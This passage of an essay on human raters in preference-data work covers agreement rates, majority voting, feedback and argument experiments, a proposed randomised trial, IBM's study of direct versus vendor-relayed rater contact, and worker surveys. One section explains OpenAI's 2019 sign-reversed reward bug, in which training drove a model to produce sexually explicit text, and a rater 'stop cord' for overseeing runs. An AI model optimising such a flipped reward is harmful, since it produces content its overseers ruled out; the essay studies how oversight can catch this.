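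This shows that talking settles the comparisons people discuss, but not that it helps them judge new ones better. Suppose two researchers disagree about the tenant's summaries, talk for five minutes and both choose B. They now agree on that comparison, whether one persuaded the other, one gave in or they tossed a coin, and they would agree just as much if they had both chosen A. The conversation will help with the next post only if it produced a rule they can apply there, such as "a small error matters if it would change what a reader does."

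The effect on new comparisons matters far more than the effect on those discussed, because people can discuss only a few comparisons. If they discuss one in a hundred, and agreement on those rises from 73% to 95% while agreement on the rest stays the same, agreement across the whole dataset rises by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers' own figures suggest that the effect of discussion does not fully carry over to comparisons people haven't discussed. The researchers had designed the task together, written its guidelines and could talk whenever they liked, but they agreed only 65% to 80% of the time on comparisons they had not discussed. They may have agreed less before working together, but they did not measure that.

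### Voting instead of talking

Having several raters judge each comparison takes none of the researchers' time. In the 2020 project, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, short of the 81% that independent errors would have produced:

0.72³ + 3(0.72²)(0.28) ≈ 0.81.

The first term is the chance that all three raters make the researchers' choice, and the second is the chance that exactly two do.

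The possible explanations for the missing four points make different predictions about how often two raters should agree with each other:

| | One rater and a researcher | Majority of three and a researcher | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2020 | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Independent errors, equally often on every comparison | 72% | 81% | 60% |
| Half of the comparisons easy, half hard | 72% | 77% | 66% |
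| Raters share a misreading on a fifth of comparisons | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| Researchers are inconsistent | 72% | 78% | 71% |

The calculation assumes that a rater makes the researchers' choice 90% of the time on easy comparisons and 54% of the time on hard ones. For the shared misreading, it assumes 20% on the comparisons that raters misread and 85% on the rest. For inconsistent researchers, it uses the earlier example's assumption that each researcher has an 84% chance of making the choice most researchers would make.

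The simplest model fails because two raters agreed far more often than it predicts. At least with these numbers, a mixture of easy and hard comparisons can't explain all three figures by itself either. But a shared misreading and inconsistent researchers each fit well, so the shortfall doesn't show whether raters misunderstood anything. The nearly equal rates in 2020, 72% between raters and 73% between raters and researchers, are also weaker evidence against a shared misreading than they look, because random slips on other comparisons can hide it.

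OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by having three researchers judge the same comparisons without discussing them. If the researchers' inconsistency were the only cause, the majority of three raters should match the majority of three researchers about 86% of the time. A shared misreading would keep the match rate well below that.

Voting saves researchers' time but uses a lot of raters' time. At five minutes per comparison, two extra votes on each of the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI released would take about 10,800 hours. A researcher answering questions full-time for a year would work about 2,000 hours. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT because of the cost. A chat room that raised agreement on new comparisons by only two or three points might still be a better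 use of time than voting. It could also correct misreadings, which voting reinforces.

### InstructGPT's held-out raters

One InstructGPT result seems to count against both screening and contact. The raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, although they had passed a screening test and could ask questions in the chat room. A separate group, the held-out raters, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. OpenAI hired them without the test to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model too. The 4.7-point gap is probably not chance, because it is more than twice its standard error even if the margins are single standard errors.

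Comparing the two groups would give good evidence about contact if both had judged the same outputs under the same guidelines and only one had used the chat room. When Ouyang and colleagues describe the held-out raters, they don't mention chat access or whether the two groups judged the same outputs. The held-out raters may have had the same chat room as everyone else.

The held-out raters may also have had easier comparisons to judge. Most training comparisons were between outputs from similar models, which can be hard to tell apart. The held-out raters evaluated finished models, some of which differed greatly. For example, in a direct comparison, the regular raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The guidelines also changed during the collection of training data, so two training raters may have judged under different versions.

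Held-out raters, who were not screened, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, so raters don't seem to need screening to recognize a large improvement. Whether they need contact with researchers is unclear, because we don't know if the held-out raters had access to the chat room. The comparison also doesn't measure how often raters agree with researchers.

### Experiments on feedback

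Controlled experiments with online workers come closer to isolating the effect of communication, though on other tasks. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, had 207 people on Mechanical Turk each review six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. They assigned people to three groups in rotation. One group got no feedback. People in the second graded their own reviews against a checklist. In the third, a member of the research team graded each review against the same checklist and added comments while the writer worked on the next one.

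The researcher also rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group its writer was in. These ratings cover the reviews people wrote after their first feedback, before any revision, so they test whether feedback carries over to new work:

| Group | People analyzed | Average rating | Change per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49 of 67 | 5.69 | −0.03 |
| Self-assessment | 20 of 67 | 6.35 | +0.25 |
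| Researcher's feedback | 36 of 73 | 6.01 | +0.10 |

Both kinds of feedback seemed to help. The researcher spent about 60 hours grading but did not do clearly better than the checklist, and the difference could be chance. If the same held for preference comparisons, a team could get much of the benefit of feedback by asking raters to check their own choices against a list of criteria. People who got the researcher's feedback did revise more of their reviews, 56.5% compared with 24.8% in the self-assessment group.

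The case for either kind of feedback is weaker than the averages suggest. Dow and colleagues excluded 25 people who quit early from the two feedback groups, but nobody from the group without feedback for that reason. They acknowledge that poor writers may have left on realizing that someone would assess their work, which would have made the remaining writers look better even if they had learned nothing. They also report the overall difference between the groups as significant at the 5% level, but the statistic they give, F(2, 102) = 3.02, corresponds to p = 0.053, just above that threshold. Online workers' ratings of the same reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

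### Experiments on argument

Arguments can correct errors that voting can't. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked online workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The guidelines were counterintuitive. For example, playing for a national team counted as having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as having lived there. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

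In one experiment, 51 workers only answered the questions, and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 also had to justify each answer, then read an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to switch. Their final answers were right 71% of the time. Their initial answers, which they gave knowing they would have to justify them, were already right 66% of the time, so more than half of the gain came before they read anyone else's argument. Like the checklist in the product-review experiment, asking workers to justify their answers requires no contact with anyone.

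Majority voting on the 20 sentences was right 58% of the time, however many workers voted. If the workers had erred independently, a majority vote among 23 of them would have been right about 78% of the time. Many of them must therefore have made the same mistakes. For the same money, the full system of justifications and counterarguments reached 84% accuracy, but only with workers whose written justifications were relatively complex. Drapeau and colleagues had picked sentences on which voting was likely to fail, so the advantage would be smaller on ordinary items.

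The researchers also compared workers' arguments with their own. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading a researcher's. Final accuracy was 71% with workers' arguments and 80% with researchers' arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of changes that ended in the right answer did not differ detectably. The researchers were much more persuasive, but not clearly better at persuading only the people who were wrong. In a project that measures agreement with researchers, that persuasiveness would raise the agreement rate whether or not the researchers were right.

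Arguments don't always help. In an early version of their system, Drapeau and colleagues showed workers an argument for each answer before they chose, and accuracy did not improve. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found a similar result with arguments, counterarguments and quoted evidence for both answers. Arguments may help people more after they have chosen an answer and have to defend it.

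Live discussion works better on some disagreements than on others. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) used possibly sarcastic product reviews and sentences from the MicroTalk study. They put workers who disagreed into group chats of three. Each person then privately chose again, with "irresolvable" as a third option. They analyzed 308 group discussions.

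Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the dispute on a subjective question, contradictory evidence or a vague definition. If everyone in a group blamed a vague definition, the odds of agreement were about three quarters lower than if nobody did. A researcher in the chat could have helped these groups by deciding what the definition meant. An experiment on discussion among workers may therefore understate the effect of contact with researchers.

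Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than the others. That person may have noticed something the others missed, or the others may have given in. Schaekermann and colleagues also offered each member 50 cents whenever the whole group gave the correct answer, which gave people a reason to go along with the group. They ran two conditions without discussion, but these had only 26 and 24 people, compared with 316 in the main condition.

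Neither argument experiment tested whether people judged new items better afterwards, and none of these studies used preference comparisons. No published trial appears to have varied contact alone in preference work. IBM's 2025 comparison of direct and relayed contact did not assign raters at random, and NVIDIA combined its clarifications to Scale's raters with heavy filtering.

### A trial that could settle the question

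A trial would need a single pool of raters, all with the same pay, guidelines, initial training and comparisons. The researchers would assign them at random to direct contact, relayed contact or no contact, and keep each group's answers from reaching the others. They would not dismiss anyone during the trial and would try to test even those who quit, to avoid the problem in the product-review experiment. After several weeks, every rater would judge comparisons that nobody had discussed. Half could resemble cases from the chat and half raise new problems, to show how far the rules carried over.

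The researchers should judge the test comparisons before the trial begins. Otherwise, agreement could rise because raters had changed the researchers' minds, as happened with the news summaries in 2020. Some of the judges should be researchers who never answer raters' questions. If raters came to agree only with the researcher in their chat room, they would have learned that person's taste rather than the team's standard.

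To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 72% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.72(0.28) + 0.77(0.23)] / 0.05² ≈ 1,200

independent comparisons. The comparisons in the trial would not be independent, because each rater judges many of them and some raters are better than others. This multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's results. If raters' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of about six percentage points, ρ is about 0.02. With 50 comparisons each, the multiplier is 1.98, so a group needs about 2,400 judgments from 48 raters.

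Having each rater make more comparisons would reduce the number of raters needed, but never below about 24 per group. InstructGPT's team of about 40 would have been too small to split into three groups. The test would be practical, since 144 raters at five minutes per comparison would take 600 hours, compared with the thousands of hours that raters spent on the 2020 project.

Better answers from the researchers would reduce the number of comparisons the trial needs. If three researchers judged each test comparison independently and the majority choice counted as the answer, the same improvement in raters would raise agreement by about six points instead of five. The required number of independent comparisons would fall from about 1,200 to about 600.

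If all 48 raters with direct contact shared one chat room, the result might depend on one especially clear or careless researcher. Six rooms of eight raters, with different researchers answering, would show how much the effect varies, but the trial would need more raters. Another group could receive the chat room answers as written additions to the guidelines, without being able to ask questions. If those raters did as well as the ones in the chat rooms, the benefit would come from the answers and not from the conversation.

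The trial should also count the faults that raters report, since agreement rates don't always reveal them. In 2019, a bug reversed the reward in one of OpenAI's training runs while the researchers were asleep. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only that. The raters and researchers would have agreed completely about those outputs, so their agreement rate would not have revealed the bug. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that they could have prevented the problem by letting any rater stop the training, much as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

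## What is lost when a vendor relays the messages

IBM's study of seven internal and 40 external raters, which ran from May 2024 to May 2025, is probably the closest published comparison of direct and relayed contact. Rosenthal and colleagues answered the internal raters immediately, but could reach the external raters only through weekly meetings with a representative of the vendor, apparently Defined.AI, which they thank in the paper.

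The study shows how much work each group put into an item and how much of that work passed review. It did not measure agreement, and the task was writing test conversations rather than comparing outputs.

### Before and after the first feedback

At each turn of a conversation, a rater asked the chatbot a question, checked the passages it had found, searched for better ones, and corrected the chatbot's answer. IBM wanted difficult conversations, because a test that every chatbot passes is of little use. The researchers therefore counted the answers a rater had to edit and the different relevant passages a conversation drew on, and treated higher numbers as signs of quality.

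Both groups began with a small pilot and wrote questions that were too easy. The researchers' feedback to both was to ask questions that the chatbot would get wrong and that needed more varied passages. They revised their slides and added worked examples for everyone. But they also met the internal raters by video and gave them some real-time feedback on a second small pilot, while the external raters got updated instructions through the representative.

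| Average per conversation | Pilot, internal | Pilot, external | Main phase, internal | Main phase, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Edited answers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

The two groups had similar results in the pilot but differed widely afterwards. The main-phase figures cover 127 internal and 491 external conversations. They make the external group look better than it was, because its raters had submitted 800 conversations and their company's quality team rejected 309 before IBM counted any.

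The internal raters then reviewed conversations from both groups, accepting 87% of the internal ones and 69% of a set of 251 external ones. If those 251 were typical, only about 42% of what the external raters originally wrote passed both checks. The reviewers also accepted 53 of 75 conversations (71%) that a language model had generated without any rater, although these drew on fewer different passages than either group's.

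### How much of the gap is length

A longer conversation has more room for edits and passages, so part of the gap comes from length alone. Dividing by the number of turns gives a fairer comparison:

| Average per turn | Pilot, internal | Pilot, external | Main phase, internal | Main phase, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Different relevant passages | 1.08 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 1.74 |

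At their own rate per turn, the external raters would have edited 5.4 answers and found 13.2 passages over 7.6 turns. Length therefore accounts for about 60% of the gap on both measures. IBM still had reason to care about the part of the gap due to length, because later turns are harder for chatbots.

External raters seem to have spent less time on each conversation because their conversations had fewer turns, not because they hurried through each turn. They took an average of 30 to 45 minutes per conversation, compared with 60 to 75 for internal raters, but at the midpoints of those ranges both groups spent just under nine minutes on each turn. Rosenthal and colleagues instead think the distance from the researchers made the external raters work faster and less carefully.

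Some of the feedback clearly got through the relay. After the pilot, external raters edited 2.6 times as many answers per turn as before, and internal raters 2.3 times as many, though the company's filtering probably explains some of the external rise. The relay worked less well for varied passages, where internal raters doubled their rate and external raters raised theirs by about half. The rule that most answers should need editing is easy to put on a slide, but how to decide where to search next is harder to write down, and a rater may learn it better by watching a researcher do it on a call.

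### Pay, experience and reviewers

The internal raters earned an hourly wage, while the external raters earned money only for accepted conversations. An external rater who added a fifth turn would probably have worked nine more minutes without extra pay. External raters therefore had good reason to stop at four turns, even if they could have messaged a researcher on Slack. Pay could also explain why the gap opened only after the pilot. The pilot conversations took little effort, and when the researchers asked for more, only the internal raters could expect more money for the extra time.

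Five of the seven internal raters had at least five years' experience with this kind of work, while 16 of the 24 external raters who answered the survey had less than three years. Experience alone is a weaker explanation, because the internal raters already had it in the pilot, when the two groups produced similar work. Experience may matter more on a harder task.

One survey result is harder to attribute to pay. The researchers asked raters to put the steps of a turn in order, and all seven internal raters gave the expected order. Of the ten external raters who had created more than 100 conversations, three gave a different order, and they had apparently repeated the same misunderstanding each time. A researcher who watched one of them work for ten minutes would probably have noticed it.

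The acceptance rates are also open to bias, because the internal raters were judging their own group's work against outsiders'. Rosenthal and colleagues looked for signs of favoritism and found that the software had automatically commented on 74% of the rejected external conversations, for example for having too few edits, and on 60% of the accepted ones. By these figures, the internal raters rejected about 36% of the conversations with a comment and 23% of those without, so they relied a good deal on their own judgment. Favoritism can't explain the differences in edits and passages, because the researchers counted those before the review.

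The study therefore can't separate the effect of the relay from the effect of pay. It's also unclear how far the results apply to preference comparisons. Raters can't cut a comparison short the way they can end a conversation after four turns, but a comparison leaves less evidence of effort. IBM could count edits and searches, whereas a rater submits a single choice whether they read each summary in full or only its first line. Researchers whose messages are relayed might find careless comparisons harder to notice than careless conversations.

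### What IBM gained from the larger group

Over the whole project, the external raters created about 5,000 conversations and the internal raters about 1,500. Rosenthal and colleagues also say the external group's questions were more varied, but they report measures of single conversations, not of the range of topics across them.

They mainly recommend having external raters write the conversations and internal raters review and repair them. A review takes 30 to 45 minutes, so an internal rater can review roughly 1.6 external conversations an hour, of which about 1.1 pass. Writing a conversation internally and having a colleague review it takes about an hour and three quarters, so an hour of internal time yields about 0.5 accepted conversations. The mixed arrangement therefore roughly doubles the number of accepted conversations per hour of internal time, but the external ones are shorter,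 so the number of accepted turns rises by only about a fifth.

The researchers also suggest giving external raters smaller and more specific jobs. An external rater might write only an opening question that forces the chatbot to ask for clarification, such as what time "the park" closes when the user hasn't named a park. Internal raters would then write the rest of the conversation. For preference comparisons, the equivalent might be to ask external raters only whether a summary is accurate, and have people who can talk to the researchers weigh accuracy against coverage.

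Another of their remedies is to build the feedback into the software. IBM's tool displayed hints while a rater worked, such as a warning that the passages were too similar, and a checklist before the rater submitted a conversation. Rosenthal and colleagues see these hints as a substitute for talking to the external raters directly. But on a scale from 1 to 5, the external raters rated the harm from losing the hints at 2.88, the second-lowest score among eight features. The internal raters, who could ask a researcher, rated it 4.29. Hints may be most useful to raters who already understand why the researchers want them followed.

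### Problems the researchers never hear about

A relay can also lose information going from the raters to the researchers. IBM never received any feedback on its tutorials from the external raters, although they could send questions through the representative. The internal raters reported problems, such as difficulty keeping passages varied across a whole conversation, and the researchers later recognized many of the same problems in the external raters' early work. The researchers used the internal raters' comments to rewrite the guidelines and make video tutorials for the external group.

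This worked because IBM could talk directly to seven people doing the same job. A lab whose raters all work through a vendor would have seen the weak conversations without learning what had confused their writers. Even a small group with direct contact can therefore help a much larger one, provided that both have the same difficulties. But an English idiom in the guidelines might confuse a newcomer abroad and not seven experienced raters in one company.

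Researchers need to know the cause of a bad label to choose the right remedy. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 people from research teams that label data. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

| Source | What has gone wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the guidelines | Feedback, retraining or removing the rater |
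| Ambiguity | The guidelines do not settle the case | Better guidelines |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the information needed to judge it | Repairing or dropping the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs | Guidelines that state whose view counts |
| Identity | The wrong kind of person, or a machine, gave the answer | Choosing different raters |

In the case of the tenant's deposit, a rater who chose summary A against the researchers' wishes might have misread the guidelines, the guidelines might not have explained how to weigh a small error, or the software might have cut off the end of the post. All three count as the same mismatch in an agreement rate. The rater often knows which it was and could explain it in one message.

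A vendor that sees only the mismatch may blame the rater. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers often treated low agreement as error, even when it was so widespread that the task itself was probably unclear. These managers rejected the work of large numbers of people and did not pay them. This is unfair to the raters and leaves the unclear guidelines in place for their replacements.

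IBM's external raters faced a similar risk, since a rejected conversation could mean redoing the work without further pay. Rosenthal and colleagues don't break down the vendor's 309 rejections by reason. If an unclear slide caused some of them, raters may have had to redo work unpaid because of the researchers' mistake, and the researchers may never have found out.

### The reversed reward

Raters could have known about the reversed reward in OpenAI's 2019 training run hours before the researchers did. Ziegler and colleagues were training the model to write cheerful continuations of book passages, and their guidelines ruled out sexually explicit text even if it was cheerful.

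The model was supposed to maximize

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation y of a passage x. The second term is a penalty for drifting from natural language. It grows when the model in training, π, makes a continuation much more likely than the original model, ρ, would have made it, and β sets its strength.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would also have earned points for moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, and the two reversals canceled out for that term. In effect, the model maximized

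−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

The language model therefore wrote fluent text that the reward model scored as low as possible, which meant explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

Better labels would not have helped, because the more consistently raters applied the rule against explicit text, the more reliably the reversed run would have rewarded that text. The raters' ordinary answers could not have revealed the problem either. A rater who saw four explicit continuations could only choose the least bad one, and that choice would have looked like any other.

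The stop cord that Ziegler and colleagues propose would have let any rater end the run at once. A Slack chat room would have been less useful, because the researchers were asleep and wouldn't have seen a message until they woke. Relaying the report through a vendor would have required at least one more person to be awake, understand it and know whom to call.

Raters may pull the cord by mistake. If 50 raters are at work and each has a 1% chance of doing so during a shift, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Requiring two raters to pull it lowers the chance to 9%. That rule would still have caught the 2019 bug, since anyone judging the outputs would have seen it. The team could also pause the run instead of ending it, so that a false alarm would waste only a few hours. Overuse is a realistic worry, as Nakano and colleagues removed a much less powerful flag button from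 WebGPT's rating form because of it.

The cord also works only if raters see outputs while the model is training. With the batched labeling that OpenAI later adopted, raters would see a broken model's outputs only in the next batch, too late to prevent the damage. To keep the benefit, a team would have to send raters a few fresh outputs throughout the run, even if it did not need the labels.

### Raters who don't know the client

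Raters who work through vendors often don't know whose model they are judging. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a former content marketer given the pseudonym Katya. Mercor added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced in the channel that it was over.

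A Slack channel full of raters doesn't prove that they are in direct contact with researchers. Katya's channel used the same software as OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat rooms, but apparently nobody in it would say what the client wanted the data for.

In her next project, Katya judged real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and practicing their English. Among other things, she rated whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Suppose a user writes, "Yesterday I go to market and buy fish." One reply corrects the verbs, and the other asks how the user cooked the fish. The correction is better if the chatbot is a language tutor, but the question may be better if it is meant as company. A rater who doesn't know which product the client is building has to guess, and many raters may make the same wrong guess.

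A lab can have good reasons to hide its name, but it could usually describe the product without identifying itself. Telling raters "These users are learning English and have asked for corrections" would settle the example and reveal very little about the lab.

Even well-paid raters may work through a vendor. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge and similar platforms as middlemen between AI labs and professionals who may earn $150 an hour or more. Working through a vendor can also leave researchers knowing less about the raters. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports on a group of Stanford students who met representatives of Scale and of Turkopticon, an organization run by MTurk workers. The students concluded that AI researchers don't always fully understand the supply chain behind their data.

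### Instructions that raters can't question

The broadest recent survey of such work in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale and WeLocalize. Only 14% said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Just 13% said they were never given tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

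In the interviews, one worker described asking what the vendor was collecting and why, and getting no straight answer. Another said that workers often didn't learn why their work had been rejected, and so couldn't improve. A fact-checker in Florida described guidelines that quickly changed three or four times, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. That figure is one person's impression, but a manager who counted each mismatch as a rater's error would conclude the opposite.

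Time limits make it even harder to ask questions. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some had five minutes for each task. If an answer takes a week, a rater with five minutes has to guess or skip the task. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short. Raters may also hesitate to complain, since 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, usually without pay.

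AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, uses at least seven subcontractors to employ some of them. A question from one of those raters may have to pass through both the subcontractor and GlobalLogic before it reaches Google. If each company forwards 80% of the questions that need a researcher's answer, only 64% reach Google, and both companies have had a chance to shorten them.

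These results probably overstate how common the problems are. The organizers piloted the survey with union members and spread it through social media and workers' networks, which would tend to attract people with complaints. Many respondents also did other kinds of work, such as rating search results. For comparison, all 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that their instructions were clear. But OpenAI asked about the instructions, while the union asked about the standards for keeping the job, and OpenAI's raters knew their employer was asking. Neither survey isolates the effect of having a vendor in between.

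GlobalLogic describes its raters differently. Its marketing page, *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions*, calls its "Expert Raters" "proactive partners" who "refine guidelines to eliminate ambiguity" and ask questions that uncover hidden problems. Some may well do so, since a vendor can give its best raters a say in the guidelines while thousands of others get only the finished document. The page gives no figures on how many questions raters ask or how many changes result, so it can't refute the workers' accounts.

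Until late 2024, Google let contract raters skip a prompt for its chatbot, Gemini, if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer. *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise*, a TechCrunch article reposted by All Global News, reports that new guidelines allowed skipping only if a prompt or response was incomplete or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. Otherwise, raters were to judge the parts they understood. One contractor objected internally that the purpose of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better qualified. After the article appeared, Google acknowledged the report and said it was "constantly working to improve factual accuracy in Gemini."

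The new rule may have been sensible for some purposes. A rater with no medical training can still tell whether an answer about a rare disease is well organized and follows the user's instructions, and Google may have wanted only that. But researchers who use the rating need to know which parts of the answer the rater understood. If the form has no place to record this and the vendor doesn't pass on the rater's objection, the researchers can't tell a careful judgment of the writing from a guess about the medicine.
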